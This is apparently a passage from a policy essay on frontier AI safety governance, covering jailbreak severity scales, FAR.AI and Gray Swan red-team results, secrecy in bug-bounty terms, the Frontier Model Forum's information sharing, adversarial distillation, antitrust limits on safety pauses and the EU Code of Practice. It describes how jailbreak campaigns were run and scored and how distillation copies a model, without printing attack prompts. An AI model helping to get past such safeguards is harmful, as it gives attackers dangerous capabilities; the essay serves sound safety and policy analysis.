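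The scales also treat secrecy differently. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in an afternoon and tells only the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, it scores 0 for discoverability because a trusted person is keeping it secret. It would score higher under FMF's scale, which rates how hard the jailbreak is to find. FMF's approach seems safer, since somebody else could find the jailbreak the next afternoon.

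Both texts cover only cyber attacks. A jailbreak that also gave access to help with biological weapons would need a separate assessment, although FMF's safeguard work is most detailed in biology.

### Scoring two invented jailbreaks

FMF places capability gain and scope under severity, and the two measures of ease under likelihood. The two cases below show the effect of the special rule for capability gain. The totals assume each category is a simple sum of its scores.

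| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total, out of 12 | 9 | 7 |

In Case A, anyone can look up the jailbreak, a novice can use it, and it works for unrelated kinds of attack, but everything it produces is already available from public tools. In Case B, the jailbreak unlocks the model's full capabilities, but finding it took a specialist team with privileged access. Adding up scores for these factors would rank Case A as more serious, even though Case B is more dangerous.

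The rule on capability gain prevents this. A gain of 0 keeps Case A at the bottom of the scale, whatever its other scores. A gain of 3 stops Case B from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find. Case B could be rated medium, high or critical, depending on FMF's cut-offs, which Tom's Hardware does not give. Under Anthropic's draft, scoring ends when the gain is 0, so Case A gets the lowest level.

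Both scales need such a rule. Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by a similar amount, since multiplying powers means adding their exponents (10² × 10³ = 10⁵). Anthropic describes its levels in roughly this way, with each several times more serious than the one below. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no danger, whatever its other scores, and adding scores can't reproduce the effect of multiplying by zero.

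FMF stresses that companies should still handle a jailbreak rated 0 through their ordinary policies. Ratings can also rise suddenly. If somebody published the technique in Case B, its ease of discovery score would go from 0 to 3 and its total from 7 to 10, even though the model hadn't changed. A sensible company would prepare for the higher rating from the start.

### When the baseline moves

Both scales measure gain against the tools available on the day of the rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would be rated serious. If a model did the same today, the gain would be 0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

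This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it has the same weakness as a moving baseline for thresholds, since another company's carelessness can lower the score. FMF's comparison includes other AI models with weaker safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and somebody finds a jailbreak that fully unlocks the first. The jailbreak scores 3 for gain. If the second company then releases its model with almost no protection, the jailbreak's score falls to 0, even though attackers are better off than before.

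A falling score therefore doesn't show that a company's safeguards are getting better. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws and the model for Anthropic's draft, handles this better by scoring lasting properties and changing circumstances separately. Each flaw gets a base score from 0 to 10 for properties that stay the same over time, and other scores cover circumstances such as whether criminals are exploiting it. Log4Shell received a base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, even though most organisations have long since fixed the flaw. FMF could similarly publish one score for what a jailbreak unlocks and another for how much that adds to the tools available at the time.

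### Would two raters agree?

A shared scale is useful only if different people reach similar scores. Anthropic gives worked examples, which should help, but it reports no trial in which several people scored the same jailbreak separately. Tom's Hardware mentions no such trial for FMF's scale. If two raters agreed on each of the four scores 80 per cent of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all four in only 41 per cent of cases (0.8⁴). Many of these disagreements would be harmless, since a one-point difference may not change the final rating. But a dispute between 0 and 1 on capability gain decides whether the other scores count.

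Raters will probably agree most about extreme cases, as the experts in the Delphi study did, and disagree more about those in between. FMF could test this before it finishes the text by having people at all six companies and some outsiders score the same 30 jailbreaks independently. It could then rewrite any definition that produced widely different scores.

Jailbreaks are also harder to score consistently than software flaws. An outsider can usually reproduce a software flaw by installing the faulty version of the program, but a jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others, and the developer can change the filters without notice.

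Whoever does the scoring may also be biased. A company that has just had a model suspended has a strong reason to conclude that the next jailbreak adds little to existing tools, while the researcher who reported it, perhaps for a reward, has a reason to conclude the opposite. Anthropic's rule that nobody may lower the calculated level offers some protection, but a company can still choose low scores for the four parts.

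With software flaws, an outside body such as the US National Vulnerability Database can publish its own score beside the vendor's. This would be harder with jailbreaks, especially under FMF's definition of the top score for gain, which compares the jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards. Normally only the developer has access to that version. Anthropic's definition is easier to check, because an experienced hacker can judge whether an answer is of expert quality without seeing the version without safeguards. FMF could keep its definition if members gave a few trusted outsiders the access needed to score serious cases independently.

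### A minimum written by outsiders

On 29 July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI published a minimum for safeguards, which FMF had not done. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes this Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a set of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI included only attacks that at least some developers already defend against, so a company that fails on one can't easily argue that defending against it is impossible.

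FAR.AI had already tested four developers' models under the same conditions, and published the results with the standard. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the team combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five risk domains.

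| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (xAI) | 448 | About $58 |

Three of these developers belong to FMF and had helped produce the same lists of safeguards, but breaking Google's model cost at most a fiftieth as much as breaking the other two. This is the best evidence that a list without a minimum allows very unequal protection. The gap also matters for the moving baseline, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. A weakly protected model therefore makes everyone less safe and, under FMF's rules, could make jailbreaks of the better-protected models look less serious.

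Google DeepMind objected to the comparison. Rohin Shah, who directs its AGI safety and alignment work, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks vary in severity. His objection is reasonable, since FAR.AI's count measures how often a model answered harmful requests, not how far the answers went beyond public tools. Some of the 249 jailbreaks might score 0 for capability gain. But Google could settle this by rating a sample of them on the scale its own industry group has proposed, preferably with an outside rater.

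FAR.AI is careful about what a pass means. It held some attacks back, and its dollar figures apply to an attacker who uses its tools. A skilled person could do better. AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak has got help with cyber attacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had held firm. (FAR.AI's results and this article share an author, so they are not wholly independent.)

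More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often a single attempt gets past safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan has tested 54 models and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. In reports from November 2026, the rate for chemical misuse was 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 69 per cent chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25 per cent chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. A minimum standard would therefore need to cover how quickly a company notices repeated attempts and closes the account, as well as how often its model refuses.

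## Secrecy, commercial interests and competition law

Gray Swan has a good reason to keep its test questions private. AI companies also withhold much about their own tests and failures, and their reasons are often harder to judge. They may want to avoid an information hazard, protect a trade secret or spare themselves embarrassment.

### Why outsiders often can't tell the reasons apart

Suppose a company finds a jailbreak that makes its model write working malware. It would have three reasons not to publish a description. Criminals could copy the method, which makes the description an information hazard. Rivals could learn how the company's filters work, which is a trade secret. Customers and regulators would learn that the filters had failed, which would embarrass the company. If the company declines to publish, it needs to mention only the information hazard, and outsiders can't judge how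 serious that hazard is without reading the description.

AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks might later help someone sue the developer for negligence. A company worried about this may prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak at all.

The Frontier Model Forum sometimes gives several reasons for secrecy at once. In its March 2025 brief on reporting biological tests, for example, it recommends keeping training data private because of possible misuse, "proprietary concerns" and the attention that disclosure might attract. A reader who learns that a company has followed this advice can't tell whether it was trying to prevent misuse or protect its commercial interests.

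Secrecy that outlasts the danger may serve commercial interests rather than safety. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's reward programme for biological and similar jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A hazard would justify silence until the company has fixed the model, and perhaps for longer if the same technique works on other companies' models. In that case, the researcher should be free to warn those companies, but the agreements do not clearly allow this.

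Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure after the government suspended the model. Safety could also explain it, because a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous after the model is fixed, though a researcher could describe the jailbreak and leave out the recipe. The article's two writers have reported jailbreaks and would benefit from looser terms, but the terms they quote do seem to protect reputations more than safety requires.

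### The three reporting tiers

FMF's March 2025 brief sorts the information from a biological safety test into three tiers, in an attempt to decide in advance who should see what.

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the participants' expertise, the models tested, sample tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers and go-betweens | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results |
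| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private datasets |

If a company tested whether its model helps novices grow a virus, the public would learn what kind of people took part, which model they used and roughly how much it helped. Trusted colleagues would also learn which steps the company considered hardest for an attacker, and why. Only the developer, the testers and perhaps a security agency would see the exact prompt that got dangerous advice out of the model. FMF would allow wider sharing of that prompt once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

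Restricting fully specified threat models makes sense, because a document that names an attacker's route and the obstacles along it is close to an attack plan. FMF would keep threat models for the gravest threats mostly private, even within trusted networks. But without the threat model, the public can't check whether a bottleneck assessment tested the right obstacle.

Private datasets are in the most restricted tier, though a footnote allows evaluators to share them through trusted networks such as FMF itself. The brief refers to "private or proprietary" datasets, so hazard is only part of the reason for restricting them. A company that paid specialists to write 500 harmless questions might still not want a competitor to have them for free.

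FMF also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private. However, Hong and colleagues published a lot about how they ran their trial with novices. They could do so because the participants worked with harmless substitutes. The recommendation may therefore be stricter than necessary for studies designed with publication in mind.

More troublingly, if a test suggests that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the brief allows researchers to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the public learns least about the most dangerous models. It also gives a company a respectable reason to say little about an embarrassing result.

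### Who counts as trusted, and what a reviewer can check

FMF includes "trusted members of the research community" in its description of a trusted network, but its brief contains no entry requirements, application process or means of appeal. Presumably whoever holds the information decides whom to trust. A company could then share its threat models with friendly experts, leave out its critics, and truthfully announce that outside specialists had reviewed its work. A scientific academy could keep the list of trusted researchers instead, just as it could choose the outsiders for the working groups.

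A reviewer who has only the public tier can rerun the public benchmarks if she has access to the model, ask whether the human participants were a fair comparison, and check that the conclusions follow from the reported results. But she can't check whether the testers chose the right threat or tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

Sometimes a reader can't tell how precise a score is. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent on a private test on which experts average 50 per cent. If the test has 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the model may be as good as the experts. With 1,000 questions the margin is about 3 points, and the model is almost certainly worse. FMF asks researchers to report the "benchmark load", which it explains as whether the benchmark is a single question or a series, and to mention any concerns about statistical power.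 It doesn't explicitly ask for the number of questions, though disclosing that wouldn't help an attacker.

A reviewer with access to the trusted tier can judge the threat model, but she probably can't tell the public what is wrong with it. She could still publish a signed verdict without the details, stating that she had read the threat model and considered the test adequate or inadequate. FMF could add such a verdict to the public tier with little hazard.

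### The private channel between the companies

The reporting tiers are guidance on what to disclose. The information-sharing agreement that FMF's members signed in the same month, March 2025, set up a channel through which six rivals can pass each other sensitive material. It covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in a model that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data;
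- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and the technical traces they leave;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical weapons or a model's ability to act by itself.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the material. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, evaluations, threat detection and safety research. A company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to repair its own filters, but not in a sales pitch.

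The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing channel to prepare guidance and test data for prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses. In May, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said they had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

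Neither account includes any figures. FMF has not said how many jailbreaks the companies exchanged, how many companies contributed, or how long the fixes took. The accounts could therefore describe either a busy channel that prevents disasters or one that carries a few files a year.

The number of contributors matters because a company can benefit without contributing. Suppose each of the six companies finds ten different jailbreaks a year, and half of them work on everyone's models. If all six share, each company learns of 25 more weaknesses in its own models (5 × 10 × 0.5). A company that withholds its findings still learns of the same 25. If every company reasoned this way, none would share anything.

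AI Frontiers has asked for public figures on how much FMF's members use the channel. Publishing totals would hardly be an information hazard, since an attacker would gain nothing from learning, for example, that six companies exchanged 60 jailbreaks and fixed most of them within two weeks. FMF has not explained why it doesn't publish such figures. It may worry that companies would share less if their exchanges were counted, or that the numbers would look small.

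### Private sharing and public reporting

In the May brief, FMF distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of an incident, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage. FMF wants laws to define reportable incidents precisely and leave enough time for analysis. It also thinks that sharing something in a voluntary channel should not by itself create a duty to report it.

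The argument against requiring companies to report everything they share with each other is that their lawyers would then advise them to share nothing. Microsoft, for example, would tell Google about fewer jailbreaks if each one led to a regulatory filing. A very broad reporting duty could also send regulators too many false alarms. FMF therefore suggests that near-misses and early warning signs should usually be shared through voluntary channels.

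But all of these recommendations also suit the companies. The public, and perhaps the government, cannot see a near-miss shared in a private channel, and FMF wants the companies that must report incidents to help define what counts as an incident. Lawmakers could address the legitimate concern with a rule that sharing an incident with rivals neither creates nor removes a duty to report it. They could also ask for a short notice within days and a full analysis later, since a regulator can often act on a warning before anyone knows the cause.

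### Copying a rival's model

Commercial and safety interests coincide most closely in the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF's) work on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company may distil its own large model to make a smaller, cheaper one. The FMF's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) is about people who covertly distil somebody else's model, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

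People who copy a model, called the teacher, send it many difficult questions and collect its answers. If they can, they also collect the reasoning behind each answer, which is especially valuable and which companies usually hide. They may ask the teacher to correct another model's reasoning, or to mark an answer and explain the mark. Then they train the student model on the results. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) acknowledges that all these methods also have harmless uses, which makes copying hard to detect.

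The safety argument against distillation is that the student model picks up the teacher's abilities but little, if any, of its safety training. Meserole, FMF's director, told Congress that no effort to secure America's critical infrastructure would work without action on adversarial distillation. He argued that once somebody openly releases a distilled model, criminals can use it without worrying about safeguards. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper from the research institute IAPS, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have identified the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a culprit.

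A company that has spent a fortune on a model has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying it cheaply. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that a related practice among researchers is largely accepted as long as they are not trying to build models that compete commercially with the AI company's own, a condition that concerns competition rather than danger.

Three invented cases show where the two interests separate.

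| What happens | Danger to the public | Commercial threat to the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up copies a model's skill at writing advertisements and sells a cheaper service | Very low | High |
| A start-up copies a model's skill at finding software flaws and adds strong safeguards | Moderate | High |
| A hobbyist distils a hacking model from an openly licensed one and publishes it without safeguards | High | Low |

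A policy designed only for safety would focus on the hobbyist. But FMF counts distillation from a permissively licensed open-source model as authorised, so under its distinction the hobbyist's work would be acceptable, while the advertising start-up's would not be if the start-up broke the terms of use.

This argument is plausible, and the fact that the companies can profit from it doesn't make it false. But FMF's brief does not measure how dangerous distilled models are. The argument would be more convincing if FMF compared these models with the models they were distilled from, and with models other developers trained independently, on both dangerous abilities and refusals. FMF's members have the specialists and tests to do this.

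In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use FMF to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Sharing the technical traces of an attack is ordinary security work. If the companies also agreed on which customers to cut off, they might be jointly excluding a competitor, which is a much more serious legal problem. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

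### How American competition law judges an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a court first asks whether there is an agreement. A company that independently decides to delay its model has not made one. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a borderline case. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AI with general human abilities. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly help the rival without the rival's consent, and once the rival consented, there might be an agreement to restrict competition.

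If there is an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them whatever the justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Safety arguments may carry little weight even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court would probably be equally unreceptive to the claim that competition in AI is too dangerous, but allows that judges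 might treat catastrophic risks to outsiders more charitably. A company would do better to argue that a joint test helps everyone make a better product, which counts in the test's favor under competition law.

Private plaintiffs who win a competition case can claim three times their losses, so a proven loss of $200 million leads to damages of $600 million. State governments can also sue, even if a federal agency has decided not to prosecute.

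### From test methods to release dates

An agreement becomes riskier as it takes more decisions away from the companies. The ratings below are approximate, and the details of a real agreement could change them.

| What competitors agree to do | What each still decides alone | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks and signs of attacks | Everything about its own products | Low |
| Use the same test method | Whether and when to release | Usually low |
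| Use the same capability threshold | What to do when a model crosses it | Low to moderate |
| Hold back any model above the threshold | Very little, once a model has crossed it | High |
| Release nothing before a certain date, or slow down training | Neither its timetable nor its pace | Very high |
| Refuse to deal with a particular rival | How it treats other firms | Often high |

Companies that share a test method can still compete on price, speed and safety, and may even compete harder because customers can compare the results. Agreeing on a release date, however, ends competition on one of the things customers care about most. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research promise is much easier to defend, although it might also slow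 the companies down.

A test method can still hurt competition if it is too expensive for small firms. A required test that costs $2 million is 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion, and 20 per cent for one that takes in $10 million. Thresholds can also hurt competition. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company which helps to set a threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. Access to a shared project can affect competition too. Members of Anthropic's Glasswing project got exclusive use of a powerful model, and an article in ProMarket warned that this alliance risked violating the Sherman Act.

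Competitors also take a legal risk if they agree to limit safety. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French news article, reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean up emissions beyond the legal requirement. The carmakers had begun by cooperating lawfully on the technology. A group that needs unanimity could face the same risk, like the six firms in the earlier example whose most reluctant member held the rule at 2. Publishing 2 as a minimum would probably be lawful, but if the firms promised each other not to exceed it, they would be doing what the carmakers did.

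### Precautions and missing guidance

*AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises companies to define a joint project narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out of it, make their own product decisions, and consider whom the project might exclude. FMF follows some of this advice. Its agreement covers only three categories of information and nine uses, and FMF says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with competition law. In its two public accounts of the agreement, FMF does not explain how they do so or say whether a competition lawyer sits in on the exchanges.

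Capabilities of concern are probably the most delicate of the three categories. If Google told its rivals that an unreleased model had become dangerously good at virology, they would learn about a biological risk, but also that a strong new model was on the way. Even if rules limited how rivals could use this information, a manager who had heard it couldn't forget it when making business decisions. One precaution, familiar from company mergers, would be to give such news only to safety staff who have no say over prices or launch dates. Companies could also leave out the launch date and any abilities unrelated to the risk.

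Official guidance is limited. In a 2014 statement, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. A year later, Congress exempted such sharing from competition law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. They had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central.

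Several groups say this uncertainty discourages useful work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally favours free markets, asked the agencies to define kinds of safety cooperation they would not challenge. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security objects that the answer often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent problem.

There is less evidence that the law has stopped developers from cooperating. Felstead suggests that when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they may have limited themselves to publicly released ones because they feared regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics repeated the suggestion in its comments to the agencies. But the companies had an obvious commercial reason not to show a competitor an unfinished product. Companies can use competition law as an excuse for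 secrecy, just as they can use information hazards, and outsiders have as much trouble checking either claim.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models until safety research could catch up. According to Holland & Knight, he proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. Eventually, governments would extend the arrangement to the rest of the world. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, which it could do without asking anyone.

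The agreement between developers is the legally difficult part. It might include checkpoints, so that a model able to break into computer systems by itself would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer continued work on it. It might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Amodei as writing that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

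Felstead had explained in June why a company's lawyers might insist on something like this. He examined a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model failed a safety test would stop work on it and notify its competitors, who would then stop work on similar models. If each company chose to stop under public pressure, the legal risk would be small, but the companies could not rely on one another to stop. A contract between them would solve that problem, but a court might well condemn it as a restriction of output. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. A plaintiff would use the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause hold as evidence of an illegal agreement.

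Officials were unsympathetic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a personal capacity that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time, because the combination could protect them from challengers. He had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, though, so he doesn't oppose all guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under the previous administration, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it, as Mondaq reports.

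The industry was also divided over a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for one. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver. He also accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which reported on the companies' separate plan for an industry regulator.

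Some lawyers believe even an agreement to slow down could be lawful under current law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. He thinks they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thought the companies had hurt themselves by talking about slowing down. He told journalists they could have announced joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. Clubic reports both opinions.

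Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "safety conversations", which could mean sharing a jailbreak or agreeing to stop training for six months. Amodei's critics are right that existing law already leaves plenty of room for sharing jailbreaks. But Lehane's remark that three companies are allowed to talk about safety doesn't show that they are allowed to promise each other to slow down. By October the request had grown, and AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

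A waiver from the agencies would probably not be enough for a binding slowdown. Mondaq notes that agencies can't create a new exemption from a statute. Their guidance may influence a judge, but it would not stop private or state lawsuits. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit has already been filed over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress. A waiver would therefore be too weak for a pause, and it would be mostly unnecessary for technical exchanges. It would help most with cooperation that falls between the two, such as joint tests of unreleased models.

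Felstead suggests that Congress amend the joint research statute to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions in response to specific dangers, and also considers a law that would require developers to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold. Such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not conspired with one another. It would also answer Gomez's objection better than a waiver would, because legislators would write the rule and it would apply to companies that took no part in the discussions. Felstead sees no sign that such a law is coming soon.

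A narrower bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt companies that exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith, or that make agreements to reduce those risks. The risks include tampering with models and apparently reconstructing a model's capabilities, which would presumably cover distillation. But the exemption would apply only if security was the companies' "exclusive purpose". Two companies that exchanged evidence that someone was copying their models would usually be trying both to prevent misuse and to protect their sales, and a court would have to decide whether the exemption covered them.

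## Other ways of organising the same work

FMF's members pay for its guidance, choose the experts who help with it, and can ignore the result. The table compares FMF with three alternatives that do similar work under different rules: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the technical consortium MLCommons, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and which several AI companies want to imitate.

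| | FMF | EU Code of Practice | MLCommons | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Frontier developers with a safety record, for a fee | Anyone with a relevant interest or expertise could apply to comment | Anyone willing to attend a working group | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public must |
| Who holds the pen | Not disclosed | Independent chairs | The working groups | FINRA, subject to government approval |
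| How disputes end | Not disclosed, though one footnote suggests that a lack of consensus leaves the default in place | The chairs decide | By consensus | FINRA decides, and firms can appeal to the government and then the courts |
| What comes out | Briefs and reports | A detailed code tied to a law | Tests and scores | Binding rules |
| What follows if a firm ignores it | Nothing formal | The firm must show that it obeys the law in some other way | At most, a poor score | A fine, suspension or expulsion |

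### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and national governments took part in the first meeting on the code, on 30 September 2024. They then divided into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered identifying severe risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside a company.

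Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each, and released the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

All participants could comment, but they did not have equal influence. They had two weeks to respond to the first draft, a deadline much easier to meet for a company with a policy department than for a charity with two employees. The developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, because they knew how their models worked and would have to follow the Code. Civil-society groups complained that the companies had better access.

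The chairs did not need the participants to agree, and agreement among 1,000 people would have been hard to reach. The European Commission could also have imposed common rules of its own if the Code had come out late or inadequate. This threat, which FMF does not have, changes the bargaining a great deal. In the earlier example of six firms, the most reluctant one held a unanimous rule at 2 because the alternative was no rule. If officials would otherwise impose a 6, the same firm does better by accepting a 4.

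### Outside testing, from the first draft to the last

The provision on outside testing is useful to follow through the drafts because companies and civil-society groups wanted opposite things from it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but its preamble allows them to use internal or external testers.

In the first draft, the chairs asked companies to let independent experts assess a model's risks and safeguards where appropriate, and left most of the details for later. Large developers and their trade associations objected that the chairs were adding a duty that was not in the law. Safety researchers and civil-society groups argued that a company should not be the only judge of its own model.

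By the third draft, in March 2025, the provision was firmer but had exceptions. A company had to obtain an independent assessment before release, unless its model was about as safe as one that had already been through the process or the company could not find a qualified assessor. The final Code keeps the duty and the exceptions but narrows the outsiders' job from assessing the risk to evaluating the model. An evaluator reports what the model can do, while a risk assessor can also object that the company studied the wrong threat or set its threshold too high.

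The final text does make the second exception harder to abuse. A company that claims it found no evaluator must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. It must also allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The chairs did not publish an account of whose comments led to which change, so we can only infer the causes. The Code kept the duty to use outside evaluators, which civil society wanted, but narrowed its scope, as the companies had asked. The duty is still much stronger than the "where appropriate" wording in FMF's 2025 report on the same subject, because a company can skip outside evaluators only if it fits one of two stated exceptions.

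Civil-society groups did worse on the list of risks. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to an optional list, and protests did not reverse this. The final Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over what they find. FMF's briefs cover three of the four named risks. The independent chairs, working through an open process, therefore arrived at much the same priorities as the companies, either because those risks are the most serious or because the same small community of specialists advised both.

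### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta is a member of FMF, while Mistral and xAI are not. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the AI Act. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show this in another way and will probably face more questions from officials. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code, but no comparable penalty backs the FMF's briefs.

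### The American consortium and the White House accord

The United States tried a looser arrangement in February 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered a consortium around its new AI Safety Institute. More than 200 organisations joined, including leading developers, universities and civil-society groups, and each signed a research agreement with NIST. NIST staff wrote the guidance, with advice from working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and capability evaluation. Like FMF briefs, the guidance was not binding on companies.

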